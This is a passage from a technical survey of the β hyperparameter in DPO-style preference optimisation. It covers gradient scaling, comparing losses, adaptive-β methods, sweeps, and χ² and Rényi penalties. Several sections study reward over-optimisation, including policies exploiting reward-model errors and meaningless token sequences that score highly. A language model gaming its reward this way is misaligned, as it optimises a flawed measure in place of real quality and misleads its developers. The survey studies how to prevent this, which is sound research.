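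The size of the initial gradient was proportional to β to within about 2% across a twentyfold range, matching the derivation. As β increased, the final KL divergence rose from 0.04 per token at β = 0.0005 to 0.35 at 0.001 and 0.83 at 0.002, then fell to 0.54 at 0.01. This conflicts with the usual interpretation of β as a penalty on KL divergence, under which the divergence should fall whenever β rises.

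A simple model of when training stops accounts for the rise and fall. Suppose that updates to a pair become negligible once the size of its gradient drops below some tolerance τ. Setting β σ(−βΔ) equal to τ and solving for the margin gives

Δ* = (1/β) log(β/τ − 1).

This equation has a positive solution Δ* only when β is greater than 2τ. For smaller β, which Kruzhilov calls the dead zone, the initial gradient β/2 is already below the tolerance τ. As β increases beyond 2τ, Δ* rises to a maximum near β = 4.6τ and then declines, because 1/β shrinks faster than the logarithm grows.

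With τ = 0.0006, the three main cases work out as follows:

- At β = 0.001, β/τ − 1 is 0.67. Its logarithm is negative, so there is no positive stopping margin.
- At β = 0.002, Δ* = log(2.33) / 0.002, or about 424.
- At β = 0.01, Δ* = log(15.67) / 0.01, or about 275.

Kruzhilov also ran a denser sweep, with one to five runs per value. The table compares some of its results with the formula. The measurements use validation pairs, which the model did not train on, and come from the point in each run where the policy separated these pairs best.

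| β | Stopping margin from the formula (τ = 0.0006) | Measured average margin | KL per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | none | 16 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | none | 28 | 0.35 |
| 0.002 | 424 | 122 | 0.83 |
| 0.0025 | 461 | 152 | 1.00 |
| 0.003 | 462 | 152 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 275 | 75 | 0.54 |
| 0.04 | 105 | 29 | 0.13 |
| 0.3 | 21 | 12 | 0.01 |

The formula predicts the shape of the curve correctly, but not its height. Over most of the range, measured margins are around 30% as large as predicted. This is unsurprising because the formula describes a single pair trained to its limit, while the measurements average over almost two thousand pairs. At β = 0.001, in the dead zone, the formula predicts no progress, yet the policy reached a third of the maximum KL divergence. Kruzhilov attributes such movement to randomness in the batches and to finite samples.

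Kruzhilov obtained τ by dividing the observed peak, about 0.00275, by 4.6, so the location of the peak is not evidence for the formula. A separate fit to the shape of the margin curve gave a τ of 0.00064, which agrees well with the first estimate, but both come from the same sweep. The tolerance τ is also specific to this set-up, since it combines noise between batches, the decline of the learning rate and the limited number of steps. A higher learning rate would lower τ and move the peak to a smaller β.

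The table also shows that the average margin is an imperfect guide to drift. The runs at β = 0.001 and β = 0.04 reached almost the same margin, but the KL divergence was nearly three times as large at β = 0.001.

### Why loss values cannot be compared across β

The DPO loss depends on β and the margin Δ only through their product. A margin of 100 at β = 0.01 and a margin of 50 at β = 0.02 both give a loss of 0.313, although the first policy has moved its log-probability gap twice as far. A margin of 29 gives a loss of 0.68 at β = 0.001 but 0.27 at β = 0.04. A developer who picked β by the lowest validation loss would therefore favour larger values even where the policies separated the answers equally well.

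Kruzhilov produced pairs of runs whose loss curves look the same. In one pair, trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers rated by GPT-4, one run used β = 0.01 and the other used β = 0.02 with half the learning rate. Both runs therefore had the same product of β and learning rate, which under SGD sets how quickly Δ grows at first. Because Δ grows at a similar rate in both runs, βΔ is initially larger in the run with the larger β. That run's gradient then fades sooner, and the other run catches up. After six passes through the data, the validation losses were 0.521 and 0.522, but the KL divergences were 0.81 per token at β = 0.01 and 0.28 at β = 0.02.

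On AlpacaEval 2, with a Qwen model as judge, the two policies had length-adjusted win rates of 48.6% at β = 0.01 and 62.4% at β = 0.02, even though their loss curves nearly coincided. In a similar comparison on HelpSteer3, with β = 0.05 and 0.1, the losses again nearly coincided, but the KL divergences differed by a factor of ten. The losses matched less closely on a noisier dialogue dataset, where the curves stayed visibly apart and differed by up to 0.03.

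A fair comparison of runs with different β needs a measure that doesn't contain the training β, such as KL divergence. Kruzhilov also scores validation pairs with β set to 1 for every run, using the policy's log-probability gap without subtracting the reference model's, so the score changes only when the policy does.

### Separating β from the step size

Dividing the DPO loss by β removes the multiplier from the gradient, and dividing by a positive constant leaves the best policy unchanged. Kruzhilov also subtracts a constant so that the loss is zero when Δ is zero. The result is the centred-softplus loss,

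(1/β) log((1 + exp(−βΔ)) / 2),

whose gradient with respect to Δ is −σ(−βΔ). At the start of training this is −½ for every β. From then on β controls only how soon the push fades, and the learning rate controls the size of the steps.

In the stopping model, the margin at which the gradient falls to τ becomes (1/β) log((1 − τ)/τ), so halving β doubles it. The gradient has no dead zone and no peak. As β approaches zero, the loss tends to −Δ/2, which is linear, so the gradient is the same at every margin. Kruzhilov treats this as a limiting case rather than a recommended setting, and the runs that used it were less stable than the others.

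The centred loss makes runs easier to compare. In a shorter version of the UltraFeedback experiment, its final training values were −17.5 at β = 0.01 and −9.0 at β = 0.02, whereas the standard losses overlapped. The centred loss does not by itself train a better model. Under SGD it is the same as DPO with the learning rate divided by β, and when Kruzhilov matched the learning rates, the scores matched too. Over eight seeds on HelpSteer3, the length-adjusted win rate was 55.5% with the centred loss and 54.7% with DPO, a difference well within the noise.

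Several other losses link β to the step size. SimPO's gradient is multiplied by β, as DPO's is. In the original form of IPO, the gradient at Δ = 0 is −1/β, so lowering β makes the first steps larger. At β = 0.1, the initial gradient has magnitude 10 for IPO and 0.05 for DPO. Under SGD, comparing the two losses at the same β and learning rate would therefore mostly measure the difference in step size.

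### How much of this applies in practice

Most developers train language models with AdamW rather than plain SGD. AdamW is an adaptive optimiser that divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of the size of that parameter's gradient. Since β multiplies both the gradient and the estimate, it cancels. The cancellation fails only when gradients are so small that a constant in the denominator, 10⁻⁸ by default, becomes important. Kruzhilov estimates from training logs that this constant halves the initial steps when β is about 0.0000007 for Qwen3-4B and 0.00001 for Mamba-2, which has a different architecture. AdamW runs with β at or below 0.000001 stayed close to the reference model, while a run at 0.001 learned normally.

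Usual settings for DPO lie between 0.01 and 0.2, so AdamW almost completely cancels the multiplier's effect in that range. Even with SGD, the whole range was above the β at which the HelpSteer3 sweep peaked, where raising β does keep the policy closer to the reference model. A developer who still uses SGD can compensate for a smaller β by raising the learning rate in proportion. The evidence comes from models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, trained with LoRA, which updates small added sets of weights, rather than in full.

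The problem with comparing losses is more general, because it follows from the formula and so occurs with any optimiser. Kruzhilov demonstrated it at β values of 0.01 to 0.1, which developers commonly use.

### Which pairs a larger β emphasises

Changing β also changes the relative weight of each pair in the gradient, and an adaptive optimiser does not cancel this. Fan and colleagues describe β in SimPO as a filter on pairs that the policy already separates well. With the target margin γ set to zero, raising β from 5 to 10 reduces the gradient weight of a pair whose length-normalised log-probability gap is 0.5 from 0.38 to 0.07. For a pair with a gap of −0.5, where the policy still favours the rejected answer, the weight rises from 4.6 to 9.9.

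DPO weights each pair's gradient by β σ(−βΔ). Differentiating this weight with respect to β shows that raising β increases it when βΔ is below about 1.28 and decreases it above that. At 1.28, the policy's implied probability of the judge's choice is 78%. A larger β therefore concentrates training on pairs that the policy ranks wrongly or with little confidence, including any that are mislabelled.

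The best β should depend on the data. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested this in *β-DPO* with two versions of a dialogue dataset. In one, both answers in each pair were close in quality. In the other, they replaced the rejected answers with text from a small fine-tuned model, which widened the gap. When they raised β from 0.1 to 0.5 on Pythia-1.4B, the win rate fell from 42% to 33% with the close pairs and rose from 7% to 31% with the wide pairs, according to Fan and colleagues' figures for the same experiment.

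### Adjusting β by batch or by pair

β-DPO changes β for each batch of training pairs. Its signal is the implicit reward margin, which is Δ multiplied by a base value β₀. The rule is

β for the batch = β₀ × [1 + α × (average margin in the batch − running average)],

where α sets how strongly β responds. With β₀ = 0.1 and α = 0.5, a batch whose average margin is 0.4 above the running average gets a β of 0.12. The method also discards a fifth of each batch, mostly pairs with unusually large or small margins, since these may be uninformative or mislabelled.

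Wu and colleagues intend a lower β to allow larger updates on close pairs. A lower β does raise the margin those pairs can eventually reach, but while βΔ is below 1.28, it also reduces the gradient, so the first updates under SGD would be smaller.

Setting β separately for each pair worked badly. On a mixture with 40% wide pairs, the win rate was 29% with a fixed β, 35% with β set for each batch and 17% with β set for each pair. The per-pair version stretched the distribution of margins, and outliers may have received extreme values of β.

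Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, made per-pair adjustment work with a different signal. Their method, ε-DPO, estimates how the current pair would look to a policy trained with a slightly different β. It needs no extra training for this. At each token, the method takes the scores that the policy and the reference model give to every possible next token. Moving these scores a little further from the reference model's imitates a smaller β, and moving them a little closer imitates a larger one. The procedure for each pair is then:

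1. Compute the log-probability gap between the two answers under the smaller, current and larger β.
2. If the gap shrinks steadily as β rises, use the smaller β for this pair.
3. If the gap grows steadily as β rises, use the larger β.
4. Otherwise leave β alone.

After the update, the average of these values becomes the starting β for the next batch. With β = 0.1 and a perturbation size ε of 0.1, the smaller and larger values are 0.091 and 0.111.

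If the policy were exactly the closed-form optimum for its β, dividing β by 1 + ε would multiply every margin by 1 + ε. The gap would widen for pairs with a positive Δ and narrow for pairs with a negative one, so the test would depend only on the sign of Δ. The token-by-token estimate is approximate and can give a different answer, but it should mostly lower β on pairs the policy has learned and raise it on pairs it still gets wrong.

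Lee and colleagues found that, on a dialogue dataset, the pairs whose β their method raised had smaller implicit reward margins on average. β-DPO does the opposite, raising β for pairs with larger margins. Lee and colleagues argue that the confusing, small-margin pairs deserve a stronger training signal, and that a large margin is an unreliable sign of a low-quality pair.

### Adjusting the target margin instead

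Two related methods leave β fixed and change SimPO's target margin γ for each pair. One is α-DPO, which appeared as AlphaDPO in Fan and colleagues' comparison. In the form that Kruzhilov gives, it replaces γ with

γ + α × (standardised implicit reward margin).

Standardising means subtracting the average margin and dividing by the standard deviation. A pair one standard deviation above the average gets a target of γ + α, so pairs that the policy has already separated more than most get higher targets.

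The other method is RMiPO, from Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*. They argue that log-probabilities are a poor signal because a stock phrase such as "That's a great question" is likely after almost any prompt. They use pointwise mutual information, log(π(y | x) / π(y)), which measures how much the prompt raises the probability of the answer. If I is this quantity for the preferred answer minus the same quantity for the rejected one, the target is

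γ = γ_min + (γ_max − γ_min) × exp(−max(0, I)).

The target stays at its maximum when the rejected answer fits the prompt at least as well as the preferred one, and decreases as the preferred answer fits increasingly better than the rejected one. If the target is limited to between 0.5 and 1.5, a difference in fit of 1 gives a target of 0.87. The target therefore tends to be lower for pairs that are easy to tell apart, whereas in α-DPO it is higher for pairs that the policy has separated well.

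Liao and colleagues adapt γ rather than β because, they argue, β only rescales gradients and doesn't move the point where training settles. This is incorrect for SimPO, whose optimal gap at 90% agreement is about (γ + 2.2) / β and so depends on both γ and β. They acknowledge that the method works only if β is already in a reasonable range.

### Gains over a fixed setting

The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama 3 8B Instruct. The scores for α-DPO and RMiPO, and for SimPO as their baseline, come from Liao and colleagues.

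| Method | What it adjusts | Change for a well-separated pair | Win rate | Fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-DPO | β, by batch | β rises | 43.4% | DPO, 40.4% |
| ε-DPO | β, by pair | β usually falls | 46.4% | DPO, 40.3% |
| α-DPO | target margin, by pair | target rises | 46.6% | SimPO, 44.7% |
| RMiPO | target margin, by pair | target usually falls | 49.1% | SimPO, 44.7% |

Each method beats its baseline, even though some adjust β in opposite directions, so these results cannot confirm either account of which pairs should get more weight. Part of the improvement may have simpler causes. In ε-DPO, the starting β can drift downwards once the policy has learned most pairs. A comparison with a schedule that lowers β equally for all pairs would show how much the per-pair adjustment contributes.

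The quality of the baselines is a larger concern. On Mistral 7B Instruct, Wu and colleagues report 23.6% for β-DPO and 21.0% for DPO, a gain of 2.6 points. Lee and colleagues report 26.8% for DPO on the same model, which they took from SimPO's developers. This is higher than the β-DPO result and 5.8 points above Wu and colleagues' DPO baseline, more than twice the gain credited to β-DPO.

Wu and colleagues' own dialogue experiments make more closely matched comparisons, and they show a smaller contribution from batch-level β than the headline gain. On Pythia-2.8B, the win rate rose from 51.5% to 55.2% with batch-level β alone and to 57.1% when data filtering was added. On Pythia-1.4B, batch-level β alone added less than one percentage point, while the two together added six percentage points.

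The six-point gain for ε-DPO on Llama 3 is also measured against the DPO score from SimPO's developers. A smaller experiment by Lee and colleagues gives better evidence. They trained Gemma 2 2B on dialogue with both DPO and ε-DPO at four values of β, from 0.01 to 0.5, and the best ε-DPO model beat the best DPO model. Four values make a coarse sweep, and an automatic preference model judged the results, but the experiment does compare ε-DPO with DPO at a β chosen from several options.

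α-DPO's advantage over SimPO is inconsistent. In Liao and colleagues' results it was about two points on Llama 3 8B Instruct and 0.2 on Mistral 7B Instruct, and on the base version of Mistral 7B α-DPO scored half a point lower. It was also the slowest method they timed, at about ten hours of training against roughly eight for DPO.

RMiPO beat SimPO by 0.8 to 6 points on all four models and took less than seven hours. Liao and colleagues say they tuned every baseline, but their scores for DPO, SimPO and ε-DPO on the two Instruct models match earlier published figures to the decimal, so these probably come from other groups' training runs. RMiPO scored within 0.6 points of SimPER on every model. SimPER has neither β nor γ and uses the model's perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts a text, as the reward. In these tests, removing both parameters therefore worked about as well as adjusting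 one of them for each pair.

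## How the strength and form of the penalty change results

Lowering β usually improves a policy up to a point and then makes it worse. The turning point varies so much between models, datasets and judges that a value copied from one project can be the worst choice in another. Some researchers have therefore changed the form of the penalty as well as its size, replacing KL divergence with measures that more heavily penalise large increases in the probability of rare answers.

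### Sweeps from 2023 and 2024

Tang and colleagues compared several losses on summarisation, treating an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the true measure of quality. They varied β widely for each loss and tested a checkpoint every 2,000 steps. As the KL divergence from the starting model grew, the win rate first rose and then fell. The curves looked alike across losses, with peaks of similar height at similar KL divergence, but the β that produced the peak was around 1 for the squared loss and mostly around 10 for the others. With DPO, β = 0.01 easily took the policy past the peak, while β = 100 kept it too close to the starting model to reach the peak.

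In a second test on the same task, a prompted PaLM-2 model compared the summaries with the reference model's. The best β was between 0.1 and 1 for every loss. For most losses, this was at least ten times smaller than in the first test, which used a different judge and opponent.

In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) trained two 7-billion-parameter chat models on UltraFeedback with five values of β. They report length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The last column below gives the share of validation pairs in which the policy itself assigns the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one.

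| β | Mistral 7B, win rate | Tulu 2 7B, win rate | Mistral 7B, pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| before DPO | 7.6% | 8.5% | 43.5% |
| 0.1 | 14.0% | 9.4% | 49.5% |
| 0.05 | 13.3% | 10.0% | 51.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.1% | 10.5% | 54.4% |
| 0.01 | 16.3% | 7.9% | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.4% | degenerate text | 70.4% |

Both models did better at some values of β below 0.1, the standard setting at the time. The benchmark has about 800 prompts, so sampling error alone is roughly one percentage point. Tulu's gain of 1.1 points could be chance, but the collapse at 0.005 is not. At 0.005, Mistral ranked more pairs correctly than at any other setting, yet it wrote worse answers than at 0.1. A smaller β also gave more tokens an extreme change in probability, which Liu and colleagues regard as the likely cause of the collapse.

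A smaller β also makes answers longer. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained Pythia-2.8B on dialogue and summarisation with β at 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05. Preferred answers averaged 80 tokens and rejected ones 76 in the dialogue data, and 38 and 35 in the summarisation data. DPO amplified this slight bias, producing answers about twice as long as those in the data, and average length rose as β fell.

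To separate length from drift, they added a term to the loss:

−log σ(βΔ + w × (length of y_w − length of y_l)).

With w = 0.01 and a preferred answer 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, the extra term is 1, which cuts the initial gradient on that pair by almost half. Policies trained this way at β = 0.05 wrote answers as short as plain DPO's at β = 0.5, but their win rates were nearly 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summarisation. Their KL divergence was also larger. Length and KL divergence were only weakly correlated, so raising β just to prevent padding also prevents useful changes to the policy.

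### A translation model that got worse as its metric improved

Translation is the hardest case for the view that smaller β is better. In *Direct Preference Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained BLOOMZ-mt, a multilingual model with 7.1 billion parameters, without human labels. The model produced eight English translations of each Chinese sentence. The researchers scored each translation by its average similarity to the whole set under BLEURT, a learned measure of translation quality, and built preference pairs from the ranking. They then tested the trained model with BLEURT and two measures not used in training: BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a human translation, and COMET, another learned measure.

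| β | BLEURT | BLEU | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| before DPO | 60.3 | 16.4 | 77.0 |
| 0.1 | 64.5 | 9.9 | 71.3 |
| 0.3 | 64.8 | 11.8 | 73.5 |
| 0.5 | 64.0 | 14.3 | 76.1 |
| 0.7 | 63.3 | 16.4 | 77.7 |
| 0.9 | 61.8 | 17.6 | 77.9 |

In Yang and colleagues' translation experiments, the policy trained at β = 0.1 gained four points on BLEURT but lost 40% of its BLEU score. They noticed that small values of β led to repetitive translations, which BLEU and COMET penalise heavily. They used 0.7 for most of their models, seven times the usual setting for chat. A developer who looked only at BLEURT would have chosen 0.3, which gives worse translations.

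BLEURT is probably a poor judge, and a better one would probably allow a lower β, but developers seldom know in advance what their judge misses. The AlpacaEval sweep has a similar weakness. GPT-4 both scored the answers in UltraFeedback and judged the trained policies, so some of the gain at low β may come from matching GPT-4's preferences. A second measure independent of the training labels, like BLEU in the BLEURT experiment, would have shown how much.

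### Newer sweeps and the settings in open recipes

In the largest recent sweep, *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) varied β and the learning rate together. They trained each of five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with all nine combinations of three learning rates and three values of β (0.01, 0.02 and 0.04). They also tried extra settings at some sizes, and scored the results on eleven benchmarks.

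For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best and worst settings differed by about 295 points of Elo, a rating computed from head-to-head wins, which means the best policy would beat the worst about 84% of the time. The best setting scored 176 points above the supervised model, but the worst settings scored below it, so preference training with badly chosen settings can make a model worse.

On their main dataset, β = 0.01 gave the best average over all eleven benchmarks at every model size. It was also the smallest value they tried, so the optimum may be lower. The result did not carry over when they trained the same models on UltraFeedback, where the best setting from the main dataset was the worst of the nine for the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models. The best setting also did not carry over reliably between model sizes, as the best one for the 1.7-billion-parameter model was the worst of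 the nine for the 4-billion one.

They also found that validation loss is a poor guide to benchmark results even when β is fixed, with rank correlations ranging from −0.67 to 0.67 across model sizes. The ranking of settings after 30% of training was a much better guide, correlating with the final ranking at 0.63 to 0.90. Each setting had only one training run, so small differences between neighbouring settings are unreliable, but a gap of 295 points is very unlikely to be noise.

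Smaller sweeps on specialised tasks show weaker effects:

- *Clinical notes.* *Aligning Language Models with Clinical Expertise* (2025) reports perplexities of 14.2, 14.0 and 14.1 for a Mistral model at β = 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. It recommends 0.05, but the spread within each setting is almost 3, so the data give little reason to prefer any of them.
- *Paraphrase detection.* In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026), β = 0.2 came out best by a modest amount. The task has one correct label for each example, which leaves less room for a policy to drift into strange text.
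- *Editing molecules.* In *Scaffold-Conditioned Preference Triplets for Controllable Molecular Optimization with Large Language Models* (2026), a larger β lowered the rate of successful edits and kept the molecules slightly closer to the originals. The best β there depends on how much of the original a chemist wants to keep.

Not all open recipes tune β. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open models, fixed β at 5 and varied the learning rate and the number of preference pairs. Performance improved up to a point that depended on the task, then declined with further training. Olmo 3's version of DPO divides each answer's log-ratio by its length, so its β can't be compared directly with a β of 0.1 in standard DPO. A 500-token answer has an effective coefficient of 5/500, or 0.01, and a 5,000-token answer has one of 0.001. With the same β, the learning rate was 7 × 10⁻⁸ for the 32-billion-parameter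 reasoning model and 1 × 10⁻⁶, about fourteen times higher, for the 7-billion-parameter instruction model.

### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Over-optimisation was first measured carefully in reinforcement learning, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people, trained a second reward model, the proxy, on its labels, and tracked the gold score while they optimised against the proxy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that direct losses also over-optimise, even though they have no separate reward model to exploit. This happened with DPO, IPO and SLiC, in models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and at a range of KL budgets.

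Because the loss depends only on the margin Δ, both answers in a pair can lose probability to answers that nobody has judged. Guo, Li and Chen (2025) call this likelihood underdetermination in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*. When they trained Pythia-6.9B on dialogue with DPO at β = 0.1, its answers became much longer during training and its win rate fell substantially.

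The KL penalty is a weak defence, partly because direct losses limit KL divergence only indirectly, through the Δ² term on the dataset's answers. In Tang and colleagues' runs with the squared loss, this term grew from about 0.03 to 3 while the KL divergence grew from about 0.3 to 30, a rise about ten times as large. The two were even less closely related at small β.

Even if the KL divergence were controlled exactly, a policy could still exploit errors in the reward model, because the penalty grows only with the logarithm of a change in probability. Suppose the reference model gives a nonsensical answer once in a million times, and a flawed reward model scores it 20 points above every ordinary answer. At β = 1, the closed-form optimum multiplies the odds of that answer by e²⁰, or about 485 million, so the optimal policy gives it 99.8% of the time. The KL penalty is less than 14, while the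 gain in measured reward is almost 20.

### Adding a χ² penalty

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, ask whether offline over-optimisation happens because the data contain too little information or because the algorithms use it badly. They argue that the algorithms are at fault, and that a penalty which tracks uncertainty would help. Their choice is the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which depends on the average of the probability ratio itself where KL divergence uses its logarithm. The central quantity is the coverage coefficient of a policy,

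C(π) = average of π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) over answers drawn from π.

C is 1 for the reference model and 100 for a policy that always gives an answer the reference model gives 1% of the time. The χ² divergence equals (C − 1)/2. A reward model trained on the reference model's answers is less reliable for policies with a high C, because few of its training examples resemble those policies' answers.

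Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO. Wherever DPO has the logarithm of the ratio z = π/π_ref, χPO has

φ(z) = z + log z,

and the loss for a pair becomes −log σ(β × [φ(z_w) − φ(z_l)]), with the quantity inside σ clipped to a fixed range. The added z comes from the χ² penalty. The logarithm remains because an optimum under χ² alone may give some answers zero probability, and then nobody can recover the reward from the policy, as the DPO derivation requires. The full objective therefore charges for both divergences, each with weight β.

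In the example of the nonsensical answer, the optimal policy under this objective at β = 1 satisfies z + log z = 21, so z is about 18 and the answer's probability rises from one to 18 in a million. Part of this restraint also applies to good answers. A rare answer that deserves one extra point of reward becomes 1.56 times as likely, against 2.72 times under KL alone. Raising β to 2.26 in the KL objective would also give 1.56, but the nonsensical answer would then appear 0.7% of the time, nearly 400 times as often as under the combined penalty. More generally, if rewards range from 0 to R, the combined penalty limits the ratio z to roughly 1 + R/β, whereas KL alone allows exp(R/β).

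The theoretical guarantee rests on four assumptions:

1. Preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, with a true reward between 0 and R.
2. Both answers in every pair come from the reference model.
3. The model can represent the optimal policy of the combined objective.
4. Implicit rewards, defined here with φ, never differ by more than some bound V between two answers to the same prompt.

Let J be a policy's average true reward, n the number of pairs, and N the number of policies that the model can represent. With probability at least 1 − δ, and with β chosen to suit the comparison policy π_c, the trained policy π̂ satisfies

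J(π_c) − J(π̂) ≤ constant × V × exp(2R) × √(C(π_c) × log(N/δ) / n).

The trained policy thus comes close to any policy the data cover well, and the number of pairs needed for a given accuracy is proportional to C(π_c). Known guarantees for DPO depend instead on the largest C among all policies the model could represent, even if the data cover the policy we hope to match well. Huang and colleagues also construct an example in which DPO either over-optimises or stays too cautious at every β, while χPO works with a suitable β.

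The guarantee describes how the error grows, but the bound can be too large to be useful in practice, since it includes a factor of exp(2R), which is about 22,000 at R = 5. The ideal β depends on coverage, which nobody knows beforehand, and with the suggested default β the error grows with C rather than √C. The theorem also gives no useful guarantee for excellent answers that the reference model almost never gives.

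Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, could prove stronger bounds for their own losses by adding a χ² term, but noticed that it can make training numerically unstable. This is probably because real answers are long. If the log-probability of each token in a 400-token answer rises by 0.05, the log-ratio for the whole answer is 20 and the probability ratio z is about 485 million. Clipping stops such a large number from dominating the loss, but it also removes the pair's gradient.

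### Rényi penalties for reward errors with heavy tails

The nonsensical answer was a single error of a fixed size, whereas *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies rewards with heavy tails, where the probability of exceeding a score falls only slowly as the score rises. Suppose the chance that an answer from the reference model scores above r is exp(−√r). With a KL budget of 0.1, a policy can move a probability of about 0.005 to answers scoring at least 400 and gain 2 points on average. It can instead move about 0.001 to answers scoring at least 10,000 and gain 10 points, or 0.0001 to answers scoring at least a million and gain 100. Average measured reward can therefore grow without limit within a fixed KL budget. This effect is called catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being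 reliable once it becomes a target.

Zhang and colleagues replace KL divergence with the Rényi divergence of order α, where α is greater than 1:

D_α = (1 / (α − 1)) × log E[(π / π_ref)^(α − 1)], averaged over answers drawn from π.

The Rényi divergence of order α tends to the KL divergence as α approaches 1, and at α = 2 it is the logarithm of the coverage coefficient C for that prompt. Higher orders penalise large ratios more heavily. If the order-2 divergence were limited to 0.1, the policy could give answers scoring above 10,000 a probability of at most 10⁻²².

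The best policy within a Rényi budget of order α drops every answer whose reward r is below a threshold t, multiplies the reference probability of each remaining answer by (r − t)^(1/(α − 1)), and rescales. The multiplier grows linearly with reward at order 2, but exponentially under a KL penalty. The result holds only if the reward is not too heavy-tailed for the chosen order and the budget is too small to put all the probability on the top-scoring answers.

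Their main theorem assumes that, for answers from the reference model, the chance of a reward deviating from its mean by more than u falls at least as fast as exp(−(u/K)^θ), up to a constant. Here K sets the scale and θ the heaviness of the tail, with θ below 1 for heavy tails. The gain in average reward over the reference model is then at most

K × (2^(1/θ) × (D_α + constant)^(1/θ) + 2).

A fixed limit on the Rényi divergence therefore caps the measured reward. The theorem does not cover true quality, so it does not show that the answers improve.

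Zhang and colleagues used online reinforcement learning, rather than a direct loss, to train Qwen2.5-1.5B on dialogue prompts against a small reward model. They tracked the score from a stronger reward model as a stand-in for true quality. Ordinary reward models looked roughly light-tailed, so the team created heavy tails by raising each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping its sign. With a KL penalty, the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed as the policy drifted. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, it rose and levelled off.

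In another experiment, a policy searched for meaningless token sequences that a reward model scores highly. The heavy tails here came from flaws in that reward model. Under the KL penalty, the target reward model's score kept rising, while an independent reward model's score rose and then fell. With penalties of order 2 and 4, the two scores rose together and then levelled off.

Both experiments gave every penalty a weight of 1. For a given policy, Rényi divergence never decreases as the order rises, so equal weights mean a heavier penalty at higher orders. A KL penalty with a larger weight might also have prevented some of the collapse. Without those runs, we cannot tell how much of the benefit comes from the form of the penalty.

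### Separating the regulariser from β

Guo and colleagues keep DPO's own regulariser but apply it to more answers. They show that, when DPO averages over every possible pair of answers, its loss has the same gradient as the sum of two terms, with λ = 1:

−β × E[s(y) × log π(y | x)] + (λ/2) × E[KL(even odds ‖ σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)))].

In the first term, s(y) is the share of comparisons that answer y wins, minus ½, so training makes answers that usually win more likely and those that usually lose less likely. The second term, where r is the implicit reward, pulls the predicted preference between any two answers towards 50–50, its value when the policy equals the reference model.

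Only the first term needs labels, but ordinary DPO computes both terms on labelled pairs alone. This leaves the total probability of the labelled answers unconstrained. If the second term covers every possible answer, all unlabelled answers have the same ratio of new to old probability at the optimum. Winning answers have a higher ratio and losing answers a lower one.

Nobody can list every possible answer, so proximalised preference optimisation (PRO) groups all the unlabelled ones into a single item. If the labelled answers have probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, the group has 0.97. This adds almost no computation to DPO. With long answers, the group holds nearly all the probability before and after training, so the loss compares each labelled answer with a fixed reference point. Probability can still shift between individual answers inside the group.

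PRO also makes λ a parameter separate from β. Guo and colleagues prove that an optimum exists whenever λ is above a threshold. They assume that the policy can be any distribution, that the second term gives some weight to every answer, and that the group contains no labelled answers. For preference pairs, λ = 1/η² is enough, where η is the share of the second term's weight that falls on labelled answers. If η is one half, λ should be at least 4.

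One test of PRO with scarce data split the dialogue pairs into single answers marked good or bad and discarded 99% of the good ones. With β = 0.003, the best value on the full data, Pythia-6.9B won only 5.6% of comparisons and produced strings of repeated, meaningless tokens. Multiplying β by 10 and by 100 did not solve the problem. Raising λ solved it, with win rates of 35% at λ = 10, 57% at 17.5 and 52% at 25. The best of these beat the 53% that PRO reached with all the data. When 99% of the bad answers were discarded instead, λ mattered much less, and the win rate stayed between 48% and 51%.

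Their condition for the optimum suggests why λ and β behave so differently. For each labelled answer, the evidence in its favour must equal λ times the average of σ(β × difference in log-ratio) − ½. Because σ never exceeds 1, the right-hand side cannot exceed λ/2, whatever β is. When good answers are rare, each one scores far above the average answer, with an s of about 0.99 compared with 0.5 in balanced data. If the evidence exceeds λ/2, no finite change in probability can balance it, and only a larger λ restores an optimum. Similarly, no β keeps DPO's margin finite when labels are unanimous.

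The gains were smaller on ordinary preference pairs. Guo and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback and swept β for each method. PRO scored 20.2% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 18.4% for DPO. On IFEval, which checks whether answers obey exact instructions, PRO scored 29.0 and DPO 19.2. DPO was slightly ahead on ARC, a set of school science questions.

### What a fair comparison needs

Each loss needs its own β and learning rate. Kruzhilov showed that β also scales the gradient under plain gradient descent, so a sweep of β at one learning rate can mix the effects of the penalty and the step size. Viano and colleagues needed β = 0.8, a learning rate of 10⁻⁷ and division by length to get good results from IPO, whereas they ran DPO with β = 0.1 and a learning rate ten times higher. With DPO's settings, IPO would have looked worse than it is. However, their own losses had an advantage,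 because they tried five values of each new parameter on one model but kept DPO at its default β of 0.1.

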